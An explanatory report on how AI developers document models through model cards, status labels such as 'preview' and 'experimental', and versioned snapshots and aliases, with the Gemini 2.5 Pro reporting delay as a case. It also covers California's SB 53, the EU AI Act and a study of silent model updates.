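# How developers document unfinished AI systems: status labels, versions and the disclosure of capabilities

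## The documents that accompany an AI model

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by training on text, images and other data. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. Customers cannot inspect the weights, so outsiders learn about the model by using it and by reading what its developer publishes: a name and version, a label such as "preview", a report of test results, a statement of how the model should behave, and a policy on severe risks.

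Those documents describe a product that changes. A developer may use a model inside the company before selling it, sell it under a label that marks it as unfinished, and alter it after customers have built their own products on it. For years developers decided for themselves what to publish about these stages. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act now require some of this disclosure.

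### Versions, reports and rules

During training, developers save successive states of the model, called checkpoints. Most are never released. A snapshot is a fixed version that customers can call by its own identifier, which often includes a date. For example, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is a snapshot of OpenAI's model GPT-4o. An alias is a model name that stays the same while the developer changes which snapshot it points to. The alias gpt-4o pointed to the August 2024 snapshot when a user asked on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, when it had started doing so. Developers do not always use the two terms consistently. OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of changes to its API, describes `chat-latest` as a snapshot, although it works as an alias because it points to whichever Instant model ChatGPT is using.

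A model report is any document in which a developer publishes a model's tests, capabilities and limits. Developers call these reports model cards, system cards or technical reports; OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is an example. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is a published statement of how a developer intends its models to behave. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a developer's rules for testing models for severe risks, like help with building a biological weapon, and for responding when a model crosses a threshold. Specifications and frameworks normally apply to many models and have their own editions, so a reader who wants to know which rules a developer applied to a given model has to compare the model's date with the dates of the editions.

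### From the model card to the system card

The model card was first proposed for systems much smaller than today's. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. Researchers had shown that commercial face-analysis software made more errors on darker-skinned women, but only after companies had put it into use. Each card would therefore give separate test results for groups defined by age, gender and skin type, and by combinations of these. It would also list the developer's intended uses and the uses it advised against. The paper included two sample cards, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for a detector of toxic comments. The template had an entry for the model's version and how it differed from earlier ones, so that readers could match a known fault to the right version. Companies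 could still withhold proprietary training methods. The team, most of them at Google, presented the paper in January 2019 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

A system card covers the product built around a model as well as the model itself. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises where data, model and product meet. It compares the model to an engine, which needs a chassis and steering to be useful; a chatbot likewise needs an interface, filters, monitoring and connections to other software. By 2025 Meta had a library of 22 system cards, many of them on the ranking systems behind Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic used the same name for long reports on new models, which included safety tests and, in OpenAI's case, results from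 outside evaluators. Microsoft wrote "Transparency Notes", and Google kept to model cards. These documents had no common format, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues think confuses people comparing products.

By 2026, model cards had become a routine part of a release. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed more than 50 in late November 2026, including 16 dated that year for Gemini, Google's main line of models. Nearly all the dates on the list are for updates, so it does not show when most cards first appeared. Developers covered by SB 53 can also use a model card to meet the law's reporting requirement.

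### Whom the laws cover, and since when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after the main training run, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework. Only these large developers face the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

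Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The thresholds may change, because the California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The Legislature said that it wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

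Other states, including New York and Illinois, have copied the approach, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Whether such laws last depends partly on Congress. As of late November 2026, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

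The European Union's computing thresholds are much lower than California's and do not depend on revenue. In the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That figure is indicative, so a narrow model above it may fall outside the rules and a versatile one below it may fall inside. Above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the provider has further duties such as adversarial testing and incident reporting.

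The provider is the company that develops a model, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is headquartered. A business that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. All this is the Commission's reading of the Act, on which it will base its enforcement, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

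The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules, including with fines, on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

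### One model from training to retirement

If a company above California's revenue threshold trains a model using more than 10^26 operations and intends to sell it in the United States and Europe, both laws apply in full. There should then be a document from each stage of the model's life.

The company should publish its safety framework on its website before training starts, because outsiders can judge later test results only against thresholds set in advance. During the run, the company saves checkpoints and tests some of them. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will pass 10^25 operations. It must also draw up technical documentation on the architecture, the training process, the data, and the computing power and energy used, which it gives to the AI Office on request but does not make public.

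Employees may start using a checkpoint, for instance to write code, while customers still have an older model. The document for this stage is a risk assessment. California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and exempts these summaries from public-records requests. The European rules cover internal use only where it is essential to providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights.

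The developer next gives limited access to outside testers and perhaps to a few chosen customers. Under the wording of SB 53, a developer that shares a model mainly so that a third party can evaluate it has not "deployed" the model and does not yet have to publish a report, but making it available to even one customer for use counts as deployment. Other documents can also be missing at this stage. For example, Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 only to approved customers, and the model has no published retirement date, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software loses support.

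A publicly released model should come with a snapshot identifier, a status label, a model report and the current behaviour specification. The report that California requires must appear no later than the model. European rules also require documentation for "downstream providers", the businesses that build the model into their own products, and a public summary of the training content. Models that never move beyond a provisional label may not get the usual documents. Google DeepMind lists no model card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and explains in a footnote that it released the model only as an experimental one. That release came before the duties described here took effect under either law.

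A developer will probably keep changing a model after releasing it. Each new snapshot should get its own identifier, and a dated entry should record when an alias switches to a different snapshot, as OpenAI did for `chat-latest` on 24 June 2026. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version but leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide what is substantial. Developers must keep the European documentation up to date throughout the model's life.

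The last document is a notice of withdrawal. Developers first declare a model deprecated, meaning it still works but has an end date or will soon get one, and later retire it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired and requests to it fail. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a longer interval for a group of image models, with notice on 2 June 2026 and removal on 1 December.

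Anthropic says it retires models to free computing capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that this forces users to switch models and deprives researchers of models they need for continuing or comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again. Until it does, nobody outside the company can run a retired model to check the claims in the model's report.

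### Who depends on the documents

For scientific reviewers and outside evaluators, a precise identifier can matter more than a long report, because they need to know exactly which version someone tested and under what conditions, and they need that version to remain available. In *Feature Request*, a post about GPT-5 on OpenAI's developer forum, a user concerned with reproducible research did not mind OpenAI keeping secret the fixed instructions it places before a user's first message, but asked for a dated snapshot "whose behavior won't change out from under published results".

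Regulators must first establish whether a law applies, which depends on figures that the developer knows best, above all the number of training operations. California has recognised this difficulty by requiring its Department of Technology to consider, when it proposes new definitions, whether outsiders could verify who meets them. Regulators then need enough detail to check a company's claims, including detail that the company would not publish. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe this as the bargain behind SB 53: companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies get the means to verify it. The European AI Office has stronger tools. It can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

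The public is the most mixed group. It includes software firms that want to know when a model will change or disappear, people who talk to a chatbot, and people who never use the model but are affected by decisions that others make with its help. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people in this last group could also use a model's card to seek a remedy. All these readers need to know what the model is for, what it does badly, and whether the model they encounter is the one the report describes. Many will never open a system card. Someone who chooses a model from a menu may see no documentation except its name and a label such as "preview".

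## Status labels: experimental, preview, beta and general availability

A status label usually appears beside a model's name in a menu, or inside the identifier that developers use in their code, as in `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`. Each company decides what its labels mean. A label can affect who may use the model, how much warning customers get before the model is withdrawn, what they can safely build on it and how the company handles their data. In 2025, it also affected when Google published safety test results.

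### Google's definitions

Google defines its status labels in a glossary for developers who use Gemini models through the API. The mid-2026 version says that stable models usually do not change, and recommends them for most production software, which is software that real customers rely on. Developers may also use preview models in production. Google normally charges for these models, may limit requests more tightly, and should give at least two weeks' notice before withdrawing them. Experimental models are typically unsuitable for production, and Google does not promise how long they will stay available. It releases them to gather feedback and to get its latest work to developers quickly. Google's release notes use "generally available", or GA, for models that the company considers stable.

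Google has changed what it means by "preview". In early 2025 it told developers that its experimental models were available "in Preview", meaning they were not for production use. It could swap one experimental model for another without notice, and it did not guarantee that any of them would become stable. In a note attached to the 2026 glossary, Google dates the present naming convention to September 2025 and warns that older models may follow different ones. Readers therefore need to know the date of a Google document to tell whether "preview" meant that a model was fit for production use.

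| Google's label | Use in production | Access | Notice before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental, early 2025 | Not intended | All API users | None; Google could substitute another model |
| Experimental, 2026 | Typically unsuitable | Tighter limits on requests | None promised |
| Preview, 2026 | Permitted | Usually paid, sometimes with tighter limits | At least two weeks |
| Stable or GA, 2026 | Recommended | Google's standard limits | No fixed period in the glossary |

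Google's changelog shows how much notice the company has given in practice before shutting down previews. On 26 February 2026 Google announced that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March, giving developers 11 days' notice unless it had warned them earlier elsewhere. Most other previews for which the changelog gives both an announcement date and a shutdown date had between 15 and 42 days' notice.

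Generally available models have not always lasted longer than previews. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as generally available on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later it deprecated the model and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, with no earlier warning in the changelog. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had lasted 16 weeks. Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October, and requests for it will go to a newer model from 15 December, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that copies software companies' announcements.

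Business customers who use the same models through Google Cloud get firmer terms. Google Cloud supports a stable model for production use from its release date and announces a retirement date once the next stable version is released. It closes the model to new users a month before retirement.

How a provider may use developers' data depends more on whether the developers pay than on the model's status label. Google's API terms let the company improve its products with data that developers outside Europe send through its free service, but not with data they send through the paid service. Google offered some experimental models for free and then sold the same models as previews, so developers could get more confidentiality by paying. OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on API customers' data by default.

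A label may also describe the service through which a model reaches customers. In early April 2026, Google released the weights of Gemma 4, a family of models, for anyone to download. Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* lists the launch stage of one of these models as "Experimental". Google can change or withdraw its hosted copy, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Conversely, Google declared Genie 4, a model that generates interactive worlds, generally available in November 2026, but developers reach it through a version of the API that Google still names "v1beta", as Releasebot records.

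### The same words at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has used "preview" for models it sold to the public. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, with a system card, as a "research preview" to subscribers on its most expensive ChatGPT plan and to paying developers. It said it wanted to understand the model's strengths and limitations. In April it gave developers about three months' notice that it would remove the preview from the API in July. Google now promises two weeks' notice for its previews.

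OpenAI has used "beta" more often for tools than for models. It launched its Assistants API, a set of functions for building chat assistants, as a beta in November 2023. The product never left beta, and in August 2025 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the API a year later. Anthropic similarly released computer use, which lets a model operate a screen, mouse and keyboard, as a public beta in October 2024. The model it ran on was generally available, so customers could rely on the model while treating computer use as unfinished.

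The label "preview" is a poor guide to who can use a model. In 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, while any developer with a billing account could use Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Withdrawal terms differ too, because Anthropic promises 60 days' notice only for publicly released models, which excludes Mythos Preview.

Other companies use these labels even more loosely. xAI sold Grok 3 as "Grok 3 Beta", Tesla for years sold driver-assistance software to the public as a "beta", and Meta's "experimental" version of Llama 4, which it entered in a public ranking, differed from the model it released. Rather than rely on the label, readers have to check who can use a system, for what, and how much notice the developer gives before changing or withdrawing it.

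### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to June 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 under the identifier `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`, which marked it as experimental. Google nonetheless promoted it as its most capable model so far, and published no model card with it. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn (2025), for their Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that the company had tested the model before release and that more safety information and model cards were "forthcoming", but a week later Google had published neither.

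Nolan and Kahn argued that Google had apparently broken promises made on three occasions. At the White House in July 2023, leading AI companies pledged to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Google later accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar commitment to report on capabilities and limits. In Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about its risk assessments, except where publication would increase risk or expose commercially sensitive information to a disproportionate degree. It also promised to explain whether outsiders, including governments, took part in those assessments. Nolan and Kahn asked whether British or American government testers had examined Gemini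 2.5 Pro, and Google did not answer.

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the model's release. The card contained a table of scores on public benchmarks, a description of intended uses and a small set of automated safety results. It listed "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations" among the tests Google had run but gave no results for them. Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, "including one coming soon", and a detailed technical report once the whole 2.5 series was generally available.

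Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that the model's six-page safety documentation had drawn new criticism. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and saw a race to the bottom on transparency. He said results might be missing because Google had not finished its safety testing, or because it had adopted a policy of withholding them until the model reached all its users. He also objected to Google's plan to publish one full report per model family, because a version adapted for coding or cybersecurity might behave very differently from the base model. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

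By 9 May Google had expanded the card to 17 pages, about half of them on dangerous capabilities. The May edition of *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* compares the model with Google's "critical capability levels", the points at which the company thinks a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of them, but that it had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, which Google sets below the critical level as an early warning. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level, and said it was testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

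The most important difference between the two cards is that only the May card disclosed that the model, available to the public since March, had set off one of Google's own warnings. Google may have published these results somewhat before 9 May, since it mentions in the May edition that it had corrected a figure in that part of the card. Either way, the public had been using the model for weeks before it could read the results.

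The May edition does not settle Bankston's question about the order of events. Google wrote that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach the critical levels. This suggests Google relied at least partly on an older model's results in deciding to release the new one. But neither card gives a date for the dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google could have completed them before release and published the results late.

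Google also changed the model's name between the two editions. It called the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in April and "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" in May, when it used "Preview" for a newer version dated 6 May. Google announced the change in a footnote, but parts of the section on dangerous capabilities still use "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" for the March model. A reader who skipped the footnote could easily attribute the March results to the May version. Google had repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests on the May version, and it inferred from the March results that the newer model had still not reached the other critical levels.

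Even the scores for the March model changed. In April, Google reported that the model broke content rules on text prompts 3.6 percentage points less often than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May, it reported a difference of 7.0 points. For prompts with images, the improvement shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8, and the gain in how safely the model followed instructions fell from 12.6 points to 4.3. Google said it had improved its tests and that the new results were not comparable with the earlier ones. Even if that is right, a reader could conclude that the April numbers were a poor guide to the model's safety.

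Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available on 17 June, twelve weeks after its first release. Google DeepMind dates the last revision of its card to 27 June. By then, Google had changed the names again to show which version was generally available. The promised technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers the whole 2.5 family. Google's later *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes such reports as similar to academic papers and confirms that this one gives more detail on the generally available 2.5 models.

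Google's denial has some support. The pledges, as Nolan and Kahn quote them, set no deadline, and Google did eventually publish dangerous-capability results. In July 2025, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies, rated Google's reporting on chemical and biological risks as moderately detailed. It rated Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4 Opus higher and found nothing comparable from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But the White House pledge covered tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", and outsiders cannot use the results to question a deployment if they are published only afterwards. The critics were right that Google had defeated much of the pledge's purpose, even if it had not clearly broken the wording.

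### Google's practice since then

Google no longer waits for a model to leave preview before it publishes a model card. It launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025, and Google DeepMind lists the card as last updated that day, so the card must have existed by then. The same is true of the previews of Gemini 3 Flash in December and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. According to Google, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) provides more essential information than earlier cards. Google also published a separate safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which covers dangerous capabilities.

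Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company to assess a new frontier model for critical capabilities before its first "external deployment", which covers any release to people outside Google, whatever the label. Google may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if its internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. Under this rule, Google would have had to assess Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it as an experimental model in March 2025. The framework would not have required Google to publish the results by any particular date, because it leaves publication to other policies and laws.

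Some Google models have never left preview. The company withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026 without making it generally available, and the changelog lists no general release of its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to mid-October. A promise to publish a technical report at general availability would have done little for users of those models. Google appears to have largely dropped the preview stage for the Gemini 4 series. It released Argon as generally available in October, followed by Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon in November.

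### What counts as deployment in California

California's SB 53 requires a report by the time a developer deploys a model, and defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition doesn't depend on the release's status label or on whether the third party pays, so a preview that is open to developers is a deployment.

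General availability has no special status in the law. If a developer sells a preview in January and makes the model generally available in June, the report is due in January. The developer must produce another in June only if it has substantially modified the model.

SB 53 was not in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it is unclear whether the model exceeded the law's computing threshold. If the law had applied, the experimental release in March would have counted as deployment, because any API user could access the model. The model card, dated 16 April, would have been about three weeks late. It would also have been incomplete, because the law requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results.

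The one exception is that a developer does not deploy a model by giving it to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This clearly covers early access for a government testing institute, or for a contractor who searches a model for weaknesses before release. Without the exception, a developer would have to publish a report before outsiders could help with the testing that the report should describe.

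A "research preview" is a harder case because the Legislature did not specify whose purpose counts. A developer could argue that it releases a preview mainly to learn how the model behaves, which is a form of evaluation, and that paying subscribers are in effect its testers. OpenAI's explanation for releasing GPT-4.5 as a research preview would fit that argument quite well.

The argument looks weak for any preview that is open to the public. Subscribers use a research preview to write code or draft documents, and "use" is the first activity in the definition of deployment. The statute also refers to the *primary* purpose, and companies commonly have several. In early 2025 Google gave three reasons for releasing experimental models: to gather feedback, to reach developers quickly and to show the pace of its innovation. Only gathering feedback is close to evaluation. Developers also learn from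 customers' use of fully released models. Google said in its July 2026 release notes, for instance, that Gemini 3.6 Flash resolved complaints about the wordiness of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was generally available. If learning from users were enough for the exception, developers could avoid the duty for almost any release.

A closed preview could count as either evaluation or deployment. Suppose a developer gives a model to twenty companies free of charge, forbids them to use it in real products and requires them to report faults. The developer would have a good case that the main purpose is evaluation. If the same companies use the model to search their own software for security flaws, they are using it for their own work, and the release looks like deployment even though the public has no access. Whether the release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations was evaluation or deployment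 depends on what those organisations did with it, not on Anthropic's choice of the word "preview".

Google's internal exception depends on how risky a release is (its example is a release to a few trusted testers), whereas California's depends on the release's purpose. A small release to trusted customers for their own work could therefore be exempt from Google's capability assessment and still require a public report in California. The law requires large developers to summarise the assessments they carried out under their own frameworks, so if a framework exempted the release, the summary might contain very little.

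SB 53 requires a report to state the model's release date but does not define "release". Google Cloud lists 17 June 2025 as the release date of `gemini-2.5-pro`, although the public had been using versions of that model since March. A developer that followed the same convention in a California report could give a date months after the first deployment, and a reader who compared that date with the report's own would wrongly conclude that the documentation had come early.

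### Warning customers and postponing reports

Releasing a model early helps uncover faults, because models behave in ways that their developers fail to predict and outside users find problems that internal testers miss. If the developer clearly states that the model may change or be withdrawn, customers can choose whether to use it before it is finished. Google's early-2025 warning not to build products on experimental models was fair, and developers who followed it had less to lose when Google replaced one.

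The main objection to status labels is that developers have made the release of reports depend on them. Google's April 2025 policy required the full technical report only at general availability, though the model was already open to the public. Kahn and Nolan noted that Google was also making it widely available to American college students during the preview period. A company could in this way gain the publicity and revenue of a major release while describing its safety documentation as not yet due. If a model never leaves preview, as with Gemini 3 Pro, such a duty never arises.

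A label is also a poor warning about safety. Google's definitions cover whether a model will stay available and whether it suits a commercial product, but not whether it has crossed an alert threshold for cyberattacks. In March 2025, "experimental" could have described both a model with no known dangerous abilities and one that had set off a warning inside the company. A user who took the label seriously would have expected bugs and sudden withdrawal, but learned nothing about the risk that the May card disclosed.

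The case for labels is therefore strongest when nothing else, such as the publication of a model card, depends on them. Google published its cards for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro on the first day of preview and still got early feedback. California's definition of deployment has a similar effect for the models it covers, because developers cannot delay the required report by calling a model a preview. Smaller developers of these models must also publish a report, although SB 53 does not require them to summarise risk assessments in it. The law requires no report for models below the computing threshold, so a label may be the only notice their users get.

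## Version names, snapshots and unannounced changes

A developer gives a model a status label at release and may leave the label unchanged for months. During that time, the developer can change the system behind the model's name, which lets it fix a fault for every customer at once. A research group that tested the model in March may therefore be using a different system in June, even if the group changed nothing itself.

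### How a request reaches a model

A program that uses a hosted model names the model in each request. If the name is an alias, the model developer's servers look up the snapshot it currently points to. On 13 January 2026, for example, OpenAI switched `gpt-realtime-mini`, an alias for a voice model, from a snapshot dated 6 October 2025 to one dated 15 December. It had released the newer snapshot four weeks earlier, so developers could test it first, and it told anyone who needed the older one which identifier to use. Developers who called the alias and missed the notice were switched to the newer model anyway.

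The snapshot determines which weights process the request, but the developer can change other parts of the system that affect the answer without changing the name. One is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a chatbot's developer puts before the user's first message. OpenAI updated the system prompt in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Safety filters, which are usually separate programs, also affect the answer by screening requests and answers for harmful content. The same model can behave differently depending on who sells it. Microsoft applies filters by default to the OpenAI models it sells through the Azure cloud service, while OpenAI's own API does not apply them, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026).

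A router may also choose which model answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, ChatGPT switched automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI later routed conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. In October it updated the fast model and began sending those conversations to it instead.

Companies can also run the weights at different levels of numerical precision. They often round weights to fewer digits, a process called quantization, because the rounded model is cheaper to run, but rounding can alter some answers. OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, so many companies can host it. Among its hosts, Together AI states the precision it uses, but Groq does not, according to Abraham and Bucknall.

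Changes to the software that feeds data to a model can also affect its results. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. The model names stayed the same, so an image test result that identifies the model only by name could be from before or after the fix.

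Developers sometimes change a system without knowing it, so even a promise to announce every change would not cover all of them. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on problems in its "Extended" setting, and it restored the old level on 4 February. In 2025 bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company found them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

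### The Silent Updates study

Abraham, of Pivotal Research, and Bucknall, of the University of Oxford, define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and a date. Their study, published in August 2026, measures whether outsiders could learn about changes from public information. It does not count silent updates.

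They chose nine developers that sell access to their own models and publish some safety documentation: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also assessed seven hosts, which are companies or services that run models for customers: Amazon's Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. Before scoring anyone, they settled on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, the withdrawal of old models, links between safety tests and released versions, the repeatability of results and support for outside monitoring. Four more questions applied only to hosts.

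One rater answered the questions from public documents and ordinary API access, and saved a passage or API response as evidence for each score, making more than 270 entries in all. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores and whether the rater had treated similar evidence alike, but did not score the companies from scratch. Where all nine developers scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples.

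The developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Cohere scored a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI because the study left out the two chatbot questions for Cohere, which has no comparable chatbot.

| What the study looked for | Developers that had it |
|---|---|
| Names in the API that contain a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
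| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Terms of service that permit outside benchmarking | 3 of 9 |
| A published list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| A changelog that flags safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to match the served model to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |

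"Pinning" a snapshot means continuing to call one fixed version of a model. All nine developers put a version or date in their model names, but four do not document that customers can pin a version. Customers of those four may have no assurance that the model behind a precise-looking name will stay the same.

The form of a name is also an unreliable guide to whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. Since the 4.6 generation of Claude, Anthropic has used names without dates for fixed snapshots, and many readers would take such a name for an alias. Abraham and Bucknall give `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias in one passage but describe names from that generation as fixed in another.

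Eight of the nine developers keep a changelog, but they use it mainly to announce new models and prices. Abraham and Bucknall are inconsistent about whether three or four developers document changes in how existing versions behave. None of the seven developers with a comparable chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot is running, so results from a company's API may not apply to its chatbot.

Anthropic is the developer that names the exact snapshot it tested, but it earns only partial credit because some of its results come from versions it never released. The API returns a model name with each answer, but that name is only the company's own claim, and outsiders have no public way to confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters match the ones the company evaluated.

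The zero for matching a served model to its evaluation depends partly on how strictly one reads the question. The study's written definition requires that an outsider be able to trace an API response to the evaluation of that snapshot using public information. Anthropic seems close to meeting this where its system card names the identifier that customers call. But in discussing the result, Abraham and Bucknall ask for a way to verify that the served and evaluated models are identical, which is much harder when a company keeps its weights secret. The zero correctly reflects the lack of such proof, but it understates the difference between Anthropic and developers that name only a product line.

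The study has other limits, most of which Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge. They did not have a second rater score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. They could not see weights, hidden prompts or routing, and Meta restricted access to its API for part of the study. The scores describe one period, and a low score means that outsiders could not verify something, which is not evidence of misconduct. The host scores are especially crude, because six of the seven hosts scored three out of four even though they differ in what they disclose. For instance, only Together AI states the numerical precision of its models.

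### deepseek-chat and GPT-5

DeepSeek has offered a model under the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. Over the next nineteen months, the name covered ten documented releases. In one of them, DeepSeek replaced both this model and its separate coding model, `deepseek-coder`, with a single new model, DeepSeek V2.5, and kept both old names so that customers' software would still work.

DeepSeek listed these releases in its changelog, so they do not count as silent updates. A developer could use the date of a test to work out which release was tested. But if a research paper reports only "we tested deepseek-chat", its readers are left with ten possible releases. They also could not have compared its results with DeepSeek's own safety tests, because DeepSeek scored zero on all seven of the study's questions about linking safety evaluations to versions.

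OpenAI's documentation of GPT-5 is far more extensive. The system card, about forty pages long, gives safety scores by category for several variants. It names the systems tested as `gpt-5-main` and `gpt-5-thinking`, while the API offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card that identifies which snapshot produced the scores. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the API on 7 August 2025, so a reader might guess that it was the snapshot with the matching date. But an auditor who later measured a different refusal rate could not tell whether the model had changed or the auditor had tested the wrong snapshot.

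DeepSeek's customers could have kept a fixed version if DeepSeek had given each release a permanent identifier alongside the alias. OpenAI already had such identifiers and only needed to print them next to the scores.

A model can also remain available under the same name for longer from one seller than from another. Anthropic stopped serving Claude 3 Haiku through its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later.

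### Detecting changes from outside

Sending the same question twice and comparing the answers will not show whether a model has changed. Models usually choose each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from the most likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness they use. Even at temperature zero, when a model should always choose the most likely token, its answers can vary because the server processes each request together with others, which can slightly change the results of the calculations.

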